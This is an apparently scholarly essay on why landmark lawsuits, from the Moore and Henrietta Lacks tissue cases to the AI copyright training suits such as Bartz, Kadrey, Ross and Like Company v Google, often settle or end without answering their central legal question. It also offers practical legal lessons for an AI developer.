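John Moore's suit concerned whether patients own tissue that a doctor has removed, whereas the gene cases concerned what a company could own. Moore went to the University of California's medical centre in Los Angeles in 1976 with a rare leukaemia, and his doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had already arranged to take parts of it for research and did not tell him. For seven years Moore travelled from Seattle so that Golde could take more blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, because Moore believed his health required it. When he asked whether his cells had any commercial value, Golde said they had none.

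By then Golde had grown a cell line, a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory, from Moore's white blood cells. The university patented the cell line in 1984. Golde had acquired rights to 75,000 shares in the biotechnology company Genetics Institute, which agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. The drug company Sandoz later joined the deal.

In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California ruled at the pleading stage, before anyone had proved these allegations. It held that Moore could sue Golde because a doctor who asks for consent to a procedure must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect his medical judgment. But the court rejected Moore's claim for conversion, the wrongful taking or use of someone else's property.

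Justice Edward Panelli's majority opinion gave several reasons for rejecting Moore's conversion claim. No court had imposed conversion liability for the use of human cells in research, and California law restricted what anyone could do with removed tissue. Panelli also wrote that the patented cell line was different from the cells in Moore's body because it was a product of human ingenuity. For this he cited *Chakrabarty*, which had allowed patents on living organisms made by humans.

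Panelli's main reason for rejecting the conversion claim was the effect on other laboratories. Conversion is a strict liability claim, so a scientist who received cells in good faith would be as liable as the doctor who had deceived the patient. Laboratories were sharing thousands of cell lines, usually for free. If using them could be conversion, Panelli wrote, a researcher would buy "a ticket in a litigation lottery" with every sample. He thought the legislature should decide whether scientists must check that the original donor consented.

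Justice Allen Broussard, who agreed about consent, objected that this reasoning did not address the case Moore had brought. Moore alleged that the people he was suing had known the value of his cells before the operation and had hidden it. The court could have let him claim against them and still protected innocent researchers. The objection is persuasive about Golde but less clearly right about the companies, since Moore would have needed to prove what they knew and when.

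The majority said it was not deciding that removed cells can never be property, and it left open whether the university and the companies could be liable for what Golde did. Moore settled before a trial could answer the second question. The duty of disclosure also has a large gap, because it does not cover an operation if the doctor had no research plans when recommending it and only later found that the tissue was valuable.

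Moore's reasoning has influenced judges elsewhere, although it binds only courts applying California law. In one Florida case, families had given tissue to a researcher studying Canavan disease, an inherited brain disorder, and the researcher later patented the gene. In 2003 a federal judge rejected the families' property claim but let them pursue a claim for unjust enrichment, which requires a defendant to give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. The case settled too, and the theory remained largely untested until the Lacks family took it up.

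### The Lacks estate's suits

Henrietta Lacks, a tobacco farmer and mother of five, died of cervical cancer in 1951, aged 31. Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital had taken cells from her tumour without her knowledge. The cells, known as HeLa, were the first human cells to keep living and dividing in a laboratory, and researchers have used them in work on vaccines against polio, HPV and COVID-19, as the University of Maryland notes.

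Henrietta Lacks's estate sued the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific in Maryland in 2021 for unjust enrichment, arguing that the company had kept selling HeLa products long after their origin was widely known. The estate did not sue the hospital or claim that Lacks had owned the cell line. Its argument avoided much of the reasoning in Moore, because a company that knows how doctors obtained the cells is not the innocent researcher Justice Panelli wanted to protect. The parties settled on confidential terms in August 2023, before the judge had ruled on the company's motion to dismiss.

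The estate then sued Ultragenyx, a Californian company that develops treatments for rare diseases, and in 2024 it sued the drug companies Novartis and Viatris. In a brief for the estate, the Lawyers' Committee (2023), a civil rights organisation, described the central question as whether companies may keep profiting from material they know others took unlawfully. The question mattered to drugmakers because HeLa cells are used throughout the industry.

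| Defendant | Outcome | Ruling on the central question |
|---|---|---|
| Thermo Fisher | Confidential settlement, August 2023 | None |
| Novartis | Confidential settlement, February 2026 | None |
| Viatris | Confidential settlement, March 2026 | None |
| Ultragenyx | Still in litigation | Claim may proceed; no final ruling |

Novartis and the family said in a joint statement that they were pleased to have resolved the matter out of court, according to PBS's *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks estate over use of her cancer cells* (2026). Viatris and the estate agreed to dismiss their case with prejudice, which means the estate cannot bring it again (Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research* (2026)). Other users of HeLa cells cannot learn from any of the settlements whether they owe anything or what price the estate accepted.

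Ultragenyx is the only defendant to have received a substantial ruling. In May 2024 Judge Deborah Boardman let the unjust enrichment claim go forward, and the estate's lawyers called the decision historic, according to ABA Journal's *Judge allows unjust enrichment suit for use of cancer patient's 'immortal' cells*. Like the ruling in Garcia, it addressed only whether the complaint was legally sufficient.

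Much of the argument since then has been about timing. Ultragenyx says the estate sued too late, but under Maryland law an out-of-state company that does business there without registering may lose the right to make that defence. In March 2025 Boardman again refused to end the case, because proof that Ultragenyx had done such business would defeat that defence, according to Law360. In the same order, the U.S. District Court's *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc* (2025), she refused an interlocutory appeal. So the first decisive issue in a case about the ethics of medical research could be whether a Californian company did enough business in Maryland. *Henrietta Lacks*, by the estate's law firm, Seeger Weiss, still described the suit as active, and no final ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

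### What biotechnology firms could rely on

*Chakrabarty* gave companies a rule they could apply to products that did not yet exist, and the Supreme Court has never withdrawn it. *Myriad* added a distinction between isolated DNA and cDNA, but only after the Patent Office had been issuing gene patents for decades. By a widely cited 2005 count, US patents claimed about a fifth of human genes. Companies had therefore bought, licensed and avoided thousands of patents without knowing whether they were valid.

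In Moore, the court quoted a congressional research office's view that resolving the uncertainty might matter more to biotechnology than how it was resolved. The 1990 decision gave researchers in California most of that certainty. They could use cells from a repository without much fear of a conversion claim, and hospitals knew what doctors had to disclose. Companies that use HeLa cells have less certainty, because unjust enrichment depends on what a company knew and how fair its profits seem to a court. They can ask what the Lacks estate would accept, but the settlements give them no figure to start from.

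Patent disputes can also reach a general ruling in ways that copyright disputes over AI training cannot. Chakrabarty could challenge a public office's refusal, as Stephen Thaler did over a machine-made picture. No office approves or refuses the training of AI models, so developers train first and wait for someone to sue. Once a court has finally held a patent claim invalid, its owner cannot enforce that claim against anyone, so Ostrer's victory protected every laboratory in the country, whereas a fair use victory protects one developer. The Federal Circuit's decision in the Ambry case also applied nationwide, while the regional circuits can disagree about AI training.

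The tissue cases are closer to the AI suits. The scientists whom Panelli wanted to protect resemble developers who train on collections that others assembled. He declined to require scientists to check how each sample was obtained, and Ross left a similar question about data suppliers out of its appeal. But Moore failed at the first step because he could not show that he owned the cells, whereas copyright law usually makes authors and photographers owners from the start. Courts therefore cannot reject most AI training claims for lack of ownership, and the disputes move on to fair use, where the outcome depends much more on the evidence.

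## Why the central question so often leaves the case

The table compares twelve of the cases. It leaves out the Concord and OpenAI suits, which are still waiting for a ruling on training.

| Case | Central question | Where it left the case | What the court decided | Whom the ruling binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getty v Stability (2025) | Is training on copyrighted pictures lawful in the UK? | Getty withdrew the claim late in the trial | Model weights that never held copies are not infringing copies | The parties and lower English courts; under appeal |
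| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2026) | Is training AI on copyrighted text fair use? | It stayed, in the form of a dispute between direct competitors | Ross's use was not fair | Federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, unless the full court rehears the case |
| Bartz v. Anthropic (2025) | The same | The parties settled before any appeal | Training was fair use; a permanent pirated library was not | The parties |
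| Kadrey v. Meta (2025) | The same | The authors offered almost no evidence of market harm | Meta's use was fair on this record | The parties |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025) | Is a chatbot a product, and is its output protected speech? | The parties settled before summary judgment | The suit could go forward | The parties |
| Gonzalez v. Google (2023) | Does Section 230 cover recommendations? | The Supreme Court found hardly any viable claim | Nothing on Section 230; Taamneh limited liability for aiding terrorism | All US courts, on aiding and abetting only |
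| Google v. Oracle (2021) | Can declaring code have copyright? | The Supreme Court assumed that it could | Google's copying was fair use | All US courts, on fair use only |
| Authors Guild v. Google (2015) | May a company copy whole books to make them searchable? | It stayed, after a judge rejected a settlement | Yes, if readers see only snippets | Federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont |
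| Diamond v. Chakrabarty (1980) | Can living things be patented? | It stayed | Yes, if humans made them | All US courts |
| Myriad (2013) | Can human genes be patented? | It stayed, but 19 of 20 plaintiffs dropped out | Isolated DNA cannot; cDNA generally can | All US courts |
| Moore (1990) | Do patients own their removed cells? | It stayed in part; a settlement ended the rest | No conversion claim, but doctors must disclose their interests | California courts |
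| Lacks suits (2021 onwards) | Must companies give up profits from tissue taken without consent? | Three defendants settled | One complaint could go forward | The parties |

In five of the twelve rows, a court gave an answer to the central question that binds other courts, and only one of those five concerns AI. Trial judges answered it in Bartz and Kadrey, but their answers bind only the parties. In the other five, either the parties ended the dispute or the judges decided it without answering the central question. The particular facts of the dispute also limited several of the courts' answers.

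### What a precedent is worth to each side

A simple model shows when the parties will settle a case for money. Suppose a plaintiff sues an AI company for J, and both sides think the plaintiff has a chance p of winning. Each side must spend C to finish the case. The plaintiff can expect to net pJ − C by continuing, so it accepts any settlement above that.

The company also has to think about the rule. If it loses, it pays J and suffers S, the harm that a bad precedent does it in later suits. If it wins, it gains G, the value of a good precedent. It will therefore pay up to p(J + S) − (1 − p)G + C to end the case. With p at 0.5, J at $100 million and C at $5 million, the result depends on S and G:

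| Harm of a bad precedent (S) | Gain from a good one (G) | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the company pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $45 million | $55 million | Settlement |
| $400 million | 0 | $45 million | $255 million | Settlement |
| $400 million | $440 million | $45 million | $35 million | The case goes on |

In the second row, the company would pay more than two and a half times the most the plaintiff could win in court. In the third row, a good precedent is valuable enough that the company prefers to risk a ruling.

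The size of the award doesn't affect whether a deal is possible, because it cancels out when the two limits are compared. A deal is possible whenever pS + 2C is at least (1 − p)G, which in the third row means G must be $420 million or less. The plaintiff's chance of winning, p, does matter. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in that row, the company will pay up to $129 million and the plaintiff will take anything above $55 million. So a company that cares about the rule tends to fight when it expects to win and settle when it doesn't.

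In Bartz, Anthropic probably had less reason to go to trial because it had already won on training and had little more precedent to gain. In Garcia, Judge Conway refused an early appeal, so the companies would have had to go through a trial about a child's death to get the speech ruling they wanted. That probably made settling more attractive.

The plaintiff in this model cares only about money, but Thomson Reuters, Getty and the music publishers also care about the precedent. Suppose the plaintiff gains exactly what the company loses from a bad precedent, and loses exactly what the company gains from a good one. In the third row, the lowest settlement the plaintiff would accept then falls from $45 million to $25 million, and a deal is possible again. Large stakes in a precedent prevent a settlement only if the two sides value the precedent differently or disagree about who will win. Some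 plaintiffs, like the groups that sued Myriad, also want something a defendant will not agree to in a settlement.

### Repeat players and the cases they choose

A repeat player is a party that expects many similar lawsuits and so cares about the rule as well as the result. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the law professor Marc Galanter (1974) contrasted repeat players, such as insurers, prosecutors and finance companies, with "one-shotters", such as accident victims, who go to court once. A repeat player can settle the cases likely to set an unfavourable precedent and take the promising ones to judgment. A one-shotter has no reason to care about the next case and will give up the chance of a favourable rule for money. Precedent should therefore come to favour repeat players, even if every judge is impartial.

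Galanter cites research on American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a federal good-faith law. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it wanted a ruling to guide its staff. It fought dealers with weak facts and settled with the others, which produced a run of favourable decisions. The US government was similarly selective, taking about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

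According to *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*, a large body of research confirms that repeat players are relatively successful. But much of it compares organisations with individuals, and winning more often does not necessarily mean shaping the rules. Galanter noted that only a small fraction of litigation involves any dispute about what the rule should be.

The injury and tissue suits match his account best, since families faced companies that expected more claims. The copyright suits match it less well because the repeat players were seeking precedent on the central question. Anthropic and Meta asked for early rulings on fair use, and OpenAI and Microsoft have now done the same. Many of their opponents are also repeat players. In Ross, the AI company was instead the small party and had gone out of business, while the established publisher got the appeals ruling.

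### Which disputes reach judgment

Even parties with no interest in the rule do not settle at random. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued this in 1984, and Klerman and Lee review how the argument has held up in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). In Priest and Klein's model, each dispute and the legal standard are points on a line. The plaintiff should win if the dispute lies on one side of the standard and lose if it lies on the other. Both parties know the standard but can only estimate where their own dispute lies.

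Cases go to trial when the plaintiff rates its chances of winning higher than the defendant does, and the gap is large enough to outweigh what settling would save. With the award and costs used above, the gap has to be more than ten percentage points.

The two sides are most likely to disagree about the plaintiff's chances in close cases. Klerman and Lee give an example in which the defendant's estimate of the facts is one standard deviation less favourable to the plaintiff than the plaintiff's own. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard, it puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent and the defendant puts it at 16. If the plaintiff thinks its case is two standard deviations on the wrong side, the estimates are 2.2 and 0.1 per cent, so the two sides nearly agree. Close cases are therefore more likely to go to trial than clear ones. Priest and Klein predicted that,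 as both sides became better at forecasting results, plaintiffs would win about half of trials.

The prediction depends on strong assumptions, including that both sides have the same amount at stake, that neither minds risk, and that they settle whenever a mutually acceptable sum exists. Most studies find win rates that differ from 50 per cent. The evidence is much stronger for the broader claim that tried cases are unrepresentative. In a study of American medical malpractice files, 10 per cent of the claims in which expert reviewers found an error went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of the other claims. Klerman found that defendants in thirteenth-century English private prosecutions were guilty in 82 per cent of the cases that the parties fought and 37 per cent of those they settled. But one study of New York injury claims found little sign that tried cases were unrepresentative.

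Tests moderately support the full model. Yun-chien Chang and William Hubbard found "strongly suggestive" support in about half a million observations from Taiwan. In *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, Peter Siegelman and Joel Waldfogel found that the model fitted four of the six types of case they examined.

The model suits a negligence claim better than a test case, because in a test case the legal standard itself is uncertain. When nobody knows whether training is fair use, a developer and an author can both expect to win, so an open question should make a trial more likely. The table seems to show the opposite. The most likely explanation is that, besides the uncertain law, the plaintiffs' cases had other weaknesses that both sides could see, such as Getty's lack of evidence about where the training took place.

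### Why a settlement does not normally erase a ruling

A company that dislikes a ruling might try to buy its removal. Before 1994, a losing party in a US federal court could often do this by settling during the appeal and asking the appeals court to vacate, or cancel, the judgment. Public Justice, an advocacy group that had filed a brief against this practice, says in *US Bancorp. Mortgage Company v. Bonner Mall Partnership* that it let wealthy repeat litigants buy and destroy decisions.

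The Supreme Court ended the routine practice of vacating judgments after a settlement in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), a dispute over a loan on an Idaho shopping centre. The lender lost in the Ninth Circuit and persuaded the justices to take the case, then settled with the borrower and asked the Court to vacate the Ninth Circuit's judgment. The justices unanimously refused. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a loser who settles gives up its appeal by choice, so it cannot complain that nobody reviewed the ruling. He added, quoting an earlier opinion, that precedents "are not merely the property of private litigants".

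The lender had argued that erasing judgments would encourage settlement. Scalia replied that it might discourage settlement earlier in a case, because some parties would risk a ruling if they knew they could have a bad one erased.

The rule has exceptions. A court will normally vacate a judgment if chance, or the winner acting alone, has made an appeal pointless. It can also vacate one after a settlement in "exceptional circumstances", but a clause in the agreement calling for this is not enough. JD Supra describes an insurance case in which the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, found such circumstances. The court had twice sent the parties to mediation, and they settled on condition that the trial judge's orders be vacated. The judge refused to vacate them, so the appeals court did.

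Because of this rule, the timing of a settlement matters. Character Technologies and Google could prevent an appeals ruling by settling, but Judge Conway's order still stands. Thermo Fisher settled with the Lacks estate before the judge had ruled on anything important, so the case produced no adverse opinion. A company that wants to avoid any unfavourable ruling has to settle before it knows how the judge will rule.

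### The argument over settlement itself

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this is a loss. Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, called settlement "the civil analogue of plea bargaining". He objected to the idea that a settlement reflects only what both sides expect from a trial. A poorer party may lack the information to predict the result, need the money at once, or be unable to pay for the case. Settling doesn't spare that party the cost of litigation either, because the defendant can lower its offer by the amount the plaintiff would have spent. In the model above, the plaintiff's costs lower its minimum from $50 million to $45 million, and costs of $20 million would lower it to $30 million.

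Fiss also doubted that the people who agree to settlements always speak for those they represent, such as a union's members or a company's shareholders. His deeper objection was that courts exist to give meaning to public law as well as to resolve disputes, and a settlement only resolves the dispute.

Issacharoff and Klonoff, in *The Public Value of Settlement*, answer Fiss from the perspective of mass litigation, where lawyers who pool many claims can match a large defendant's resources. Fiss accepted that rich defendants sometimes face as much pressure as poor plaintiffs but thought it rare. *Bartz* supports Issacharoff and Klonoff, because class certification put Anthropic in that position. The law professor Michael Moffitt, in *Three Things To Be Against*, thought many of the issues Fiss raised needed more nuanced treatment.

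Other critics say that people with a grievance have no duty to set a precedent. This objection is hard to answer in a case like Garcia, where continuing the suit would have meant years of evidence about a dead child for the benefit of strangers. But Fiss's point about public law still holds. Other families had an interest in a ruling on chatbot design, but neither side in the negotiations had any duty to them, and the question went unanswered even though no party behaved badly.

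### Judges who decide no more than they must

Judges removed the central question themselves in Gonzalez and Oracle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended this practice, which he called minimalism, in *One Case at a Time* (1999). A minimalist judge rules narrowly, deciding the case at hand and little else, and shallowly, giving reasons that people with different theories can accept, which helps a divided court agree. Sunstein argued that minimalism makes mistakes less harmful and leaves more room for elected bodies. He thought it especially suitable where facts or technology are changing fast, and Justice Breyer gave such change as his reason for ruling narrowly in Oracle.

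Sunstein didn't recommend narrow rulings in every case. He acknowledged that they leave later judges and litigants to do the work of deciding, and that they serve people poorly when they need to plan.

Frederick Schauer, another legal scholar, was more worried about the rules that judges do make. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), he argued that a judge who frames a general rule while looking at one dispute tends to treat that dispute as typical and, distracted by its vivid facts, overlook the other disputes the rule will govern. In the training cases, a general rule drawn from Ross, where a company copied a rival to replace it, would probably have condemned training, while one drawn from Kadrey, where the authors had no evidence of harm, would have approved it.

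Priest and Klein's work makes Schauer's worry more serious, because litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes. If Galanter is also right, the distortion favors repeat litigants. A narrow ruling limits the damage, since a ruling in an unusual case then applies only to similar cases. Legislators can also be swayed by vivid examples, but they can at least collect others before they vote.

Minimalism explains trial judges' decisions less well. Judge Chhabria's long dictum in Kadrey suggests that he wanted to influence the law, but he could only try to persuade, because a district court's rulings don't bind other courts and the plaintiffs' evidence didn't let him turn his broader view into a holding.

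### Who happens to sue whom

Some of the narrowing comes from the timing and facts of a case rather than from strategy or judicial caution. The first appeals ruling on AI training concerned a search engine because Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, before chatbots were a mass product. Getty's training claim depended on where some researchers had rented their servers. The Gonzalez family needed to link YouTube's recommendations to one particular attack, and their complaint could not do so.

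Early plaintiffs also had to guess what evidence would matter. The thirteen authors suing Meta gathered theirs before any judge had explained market dilution.

Other disputes never become lawsuits. The Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp all licensed material to OpenAI between 2023 and 2024. They had valuable archives and money for lawyers, so they would have made strong plaintiffs. Such licensing leaves the courts with publishers who could not get a deal or did not want one. Galanter similarly suggested that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up before suing.

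### Whether famous cases are really narrower

The table cannot prove that famous cases settle less law than obscure ones, because it mixes cases that were famous from the start, like Garcia, with cases that became famous for their result, like Chakrabarty. A fair test would start with every suit that people called a landmark when it was filed, and follow each to its end.

The limited evidence suggests that observers expect too much of these cases. Klerman and Lee estimate that around two-thirds of US lawsuits settle, so a famous case that settles is typical. Some questions may also seem to have dropped out only because they have not come up yet. Ross took six years to reach an appeals ruling, Google Books ten, and Google v. Oracle eleven from complaint to final decision. Most of the AI suits are younger than that.

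People also tend to call a case a "landmark" too early, when the complaint lists every claim in its broadest form and lawyers and campaigners on both sides have reasons to stress the case's importance. Later steps then narrow the case. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes complained in 1904 that people call cases great because of "some accident of immediate overwhelming interest" rather than their importance to future law.

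Fame probably has some effect of its own. It raises the value of the precedent, which in the model makes a defendant who fears losing willing to pay more to settle and a confident one more likely to fight. It also attracts outside money and briefs, which help plaintiffs hold out. These effects work in opposite directions, so there is little reason to think that fame by itself makes rulings narrower.

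### Like Company v Google: referring the question to a higher court

A European Union procedure partly separates a legal question from the lawsuit in which it arose. A national court that is unsure what EU law means can pause its case and ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The Court of Justice interprets the law, and the national court then decides the dispute. According to the Court's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar problem. A trial judge can therefore get in one step the kind of ruling that usually takes two rounds of appeal in the United States.

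The Court's first case on generative AI came from Hungary. Like Company, which runs news websites, sued Google over Gemini, a chatbot that can retrieve web pages while composing an answer. The company relied on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions. Two were about whether training a language model on press articles infringes the publisher's right or falls under the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text. The other two were about the chatbot's answers.

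*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the example in evidence. The website had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, the reply described a 25-metre pool and critics' fears, neither of which was in the original.

The Grand Chamber, the enlarged bench that takes important cases, heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Hengeler Mueller, Google's law firm. An Advocate General, an independent adviser, then proposes a ruling to the judges. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advised the Court not to answer the training questions. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in Szpunar's view training is not an "online use" of a press publication anyway. The questions were therefore hypothetical, and the Court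 answers only questions that matter to the dispute.

The central question may go undecided in this case too, because of a gap in the evidence similar to the one that ended Getty's claim. The European procedure limits the parties' control over a question, but it still needs a suitable case. A settlement can also remove the question, since a national court can withdraw its questions if the dispute ends before the judgment is due.

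Szpunar then discussed training anyway. He thought the text and data mining exception generally permits it, and he considered whether EU law can reach training outside the Union. He called some of these views provisional and reserved the right to refine them. These views have a weaker status than an American judge's dictum, because the whole opinion is only advice.

He proposed a rule for the chatbot's answers. Google could infringe if Gemini got round a paywall or another technical barrier, or if an answer reused an article's wording and form so recognisably that the reader no longer needed the original. Anyone would still be free to repeat the facts. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet this test, so Like Company could obtain a rule for all European publishers and still lose its own case.

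Schauer feared that courts would give broad answers based on poor facts, and critics raised this concern both before and after Szpunar's opinion. Beforehand, the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called the Hungarian questions "factually murky" because they confused chatbots, language models and search engines. It urged caution because a rash decision could push Europe towards paid licensing and AI services from foreign multinationals without solving the problem of fair payment to creators. Afterwards, Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 premises about markets in Szpunar's reasoning, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, which no competition authority has found.

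Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation, and no judgment had been reported by early December 2026. If the judges follow Szpunar, courts in all 27 member states will have a rule about chatbots that retrieve news but still none about training.

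## What developers can learn from narrow rulings and settlements

An AI company has to make decisions before the courts have settled the law that applies to them. Suppose a Californian start-up is planning a general-purpose language model in December 2026 and wants to sell a chatbot in the United States, Britain and the European Union. It must decide where to get its training text, where to train, what its product will compete with, how to filter the chatbot's answers and whether to let children use it. The rulings and settlements give it useful guidance on obtaining books and on what to keep out of the answers, but much less on the question that matters most to it, whether it may train on other people's work at all.

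### Five decisions for a new language model

The start-up should not download pirated books. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether a company may do so for training, but buying the books is safer under either view and costs far less than losing. If each book cost $30, the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement would have cost about $14.5 million before scanning, roughly a hundredth of what Anthropic paid. The start-up should also follow Anthropic's scanning procedure closely, because Alsup approved it on the basis that Anthropic destroyed the printed books and kept the files to itself.

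Buying books does not make training on them lawful. An author who could prove market dilution to a judge who agreed with Chhabria would probably win even if the start-up had bought every book. Other kinds of text are also riskier. Claims over news articles copied from the web are still before Judge Stein. Ross did not contest its responsibility for its data supplier's copying, so developers cannot learn from its appeal when they can rely on a supplier's assurances.

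The Getty ruling makes training outside Britain attractive, but the benefit to a start-up is limited. If its servers are in the United States, it still needs the fair use defence there. Getty's appeal could also change the British position for models that people download, and Advocate General Szpunar has considered whether EU law can apply to training outside the Union.

The start-up has an appeals ruling on competition to work from. While the *Ross* opinion stands, the start-up should not train on a rival's material to build a replacement for the rival's product. A general chatbot is safer. The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a growing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which helps the start-up on the first fair use factor. But a model that can produce more kinds of writing can also flood more markets, which could expose the start-up to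 more claims of market harm on the fourth factor.

Lawyers can cite authority for and against those claims. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), the US Copyright Office endorsed a possible dilution theory in May 2025, in guidance that does not bind courts. The same month, in *Romanova v. Amilus*, Judge Leval of the Second Circuit stressed a narrower harm, which occurs when a copier gives the public the original's protected expression. A flood of new novels that copy nobody would not cause that harm. Stein has to follow Second Circuit decisions, but *Romanova* did not concern AI.

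Courts agree most about filtering. Alsup and Chhabria both relied on the lack of evidence that the models' answers repeated the authors' books at any length. The Copyright Office also thought effective guardrails could help a developer on the third factor, the amount copied. The start-up should therefore test its model for memorised text before release and keep the results as evidence, although no court has set a safe number of words.

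A filter helps less when the complaint is about the model itself. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, and Justice Smith's reasoning in *Getty* leaves room for a claim against a downloaded model that contains copies. A company selling in Europe should also remove duplicates from its training data, because repetition is the most likely cause of memorisation.

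The start-up has the least guidance about children. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* shows which omissions a family's lawyers will list, such as missing age checks, but she decided only that the suit could go forward. The settlement terms are undisclosed, so the start-up does not know what the claims were worth. Barring under-18s from open-ended conversations, as Character Technologies did, is the cautious choice, but a general assistant would lose more by doing so, because pupils use such assistants for homework. Parental controls are a compromise that no court has yet approved. Because families sue over missing safeguards and the states sue over false promises of safety, the start-up has a reason to add safeguards and a reason not to advertise them.

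### The case for gradual law

Most of this guidance comes from rulings that settled little beyond the dispute between the parties. The facts that limited those rulings are mostly within a developer's control, such as whether it copies a competitor, keeps a pirated library or lets its chatbot repeat long passages. A single rule for all training, made in 2023, would have either excused Ross or condemned systems that don't harm anyone's sales. Courts also lacked the evidence to make finer distinctions then, because much of what they now know about memorisation, filters and book sales came from the lawsuits.

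Judges can also correct one another, or themselves, before a mistake spreads. Chhabria disputed Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren two days after Alsup made it. Judge Bibas changed his mind about headnotes and later called the issues he sent to the Third Circuit "hard". After *Kadrey*, authors who sue know they need evidence of lost sales, and a later judge can reach a different result without overruling anyone.

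Settlements let investors estimate what a pirated library could cost a developer. They can multiply the number of registered books by about $3,000 without predicting how an appeals court would rule. Companies have also changed course before a court compelled them. Anthropic was buying printed books in 2024, the year before Alsup ruled, and Character Technologies restricted minors before it settled. A final ruling matters less if companies respond to the first serious sign of liability.

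### Whether judge-made law improves

Economists have offered reasons to expect this kind of law to improve over time. Paul Rubin argued in 1977 that people go to court over bad rules more often than over good ones. Suppose a rule costs developers $100 million a year and is worth $60 million a year to authors. Developers then gain more from overturning the rule than authors gain from keeping it. As in the settlement model, unequal stakes in a precedent can make a deal impossible, so developers keep challenging the rule in court. Bad rules should therefore disappear faster than good ones, even if judges never consider efficiency.

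*Judge Made Law* (Rubin, 1998) reviewed two decades of work on the idea and concluded that such models had not explained why judge-made law would be efficient. Rubin's own argument depends on parties who expect more disputes of the same kind, which describes OpenAI and the New York Times but not a bereaved family. A party that keeps challenging a bad precedent may strengthen it by losing again. In the most influential criticism, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that the law could come to favour whichever side organises and pays for litigation more easily, whether or not its rule is better. Rubin's *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982) built on this point, arguing that interest groups can use the courts much as they use legislatures.

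*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) describes Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer's argument that the law improves on average because of how judges treat precedents they dislike. In their account, appeals courts usually distinguish an earlier case instead of overruling it. They keep the old rule and add a new fact that limits it, so the law takes in more information over time. The training cases partly fit this account. *Ross* made direct competition important, *Bartz* added the source of the copies, and *Kadrey* added the possibility of market dilution.

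Overruling works differently. In *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) modelled judges who replace rules to suit their own preferences, although doing so is burdensome for them, and found that the rules became unstable and rarely efficient. The dispute over pirated downloads looks more like overruling, because a developer cannot combine Alsup's and Chhabria's views into one more detailed rule.

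Shleifer then worked with Anthony Niblett and Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, to test whether judge-made law becomes settled in practice. They read 461 state appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction disputes. Under this rule, a homeowner whose new windows let in rain cannot sue the builder for negligence if the only loss is the cost of refitting them, and has to rely on the contract instead. If the rain ruins the furniture, a negligence claim is possible. Most states recognise a few exceptions, such as fraud, but some courts have created others that courts elsewhere reject.

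For about 20 years, courts allowed exceptions less and less often. By the end of the period, the disputed exceptions were becoming more common again, although the building industry had not changed much. Niblett and colleagues wrote that they would have found convergence if they had done the study ten years earlier. States also differed widely, with New York's courts allowing an exception in 16 per cent of cases and California's in 53 per cent.

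These results are most relevant to the chatbot injury suits, which also usually rest on state law. They are weaker evidence about copyright, where the US Supreme Court can impose one rule on every federal court, though it seldom does so for new technology. According to Yelderman (2023), fewer than 15 per cent of its recent copyright cases involved any technological development after Congress passed the relevant law.

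The study also offers some support for developing law gradually. Courts applied the rule with only its standard exceptions in about 88 per cent of cases, and states with more cases used the disputed exceptions less often. A builder in New York could therefore predict the result fairly well. A chatbot company that serves every state would find this harder, and its technology changes much faster than construction.

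### What the uncertainty costs

Depoorter argues in *Technology and Uncertainty* that technological change makes copyright law slow as well as uncertain. Lawmakers wait because they cannot tell what a new technology will do, and copyright relies on open-ended standards, such as fair use, that leave many questions to later cases. Meanwhile, some people overestimate what the law forbids and abandon useful projects, while others underestimate it and cause harm. People also get used to the technology, so they resist when a court finally restricts it.

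The law can take years to settle. Rosenblatt and Singer's *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up* (2026) examines six technologies that disrupted the music industry. It measures the time from when each became a mass medium to the last significant ruling or statute about it. Sound recordings became a mass medium in 1901 but had no federal copyright until 1972. The delays have generally become shorter, but the shortest in the United States was eight years, for services that host users' uploads. Eight years from the launch of ChatGPT would be November 2030, and the start-up will probably have trained several models by then.

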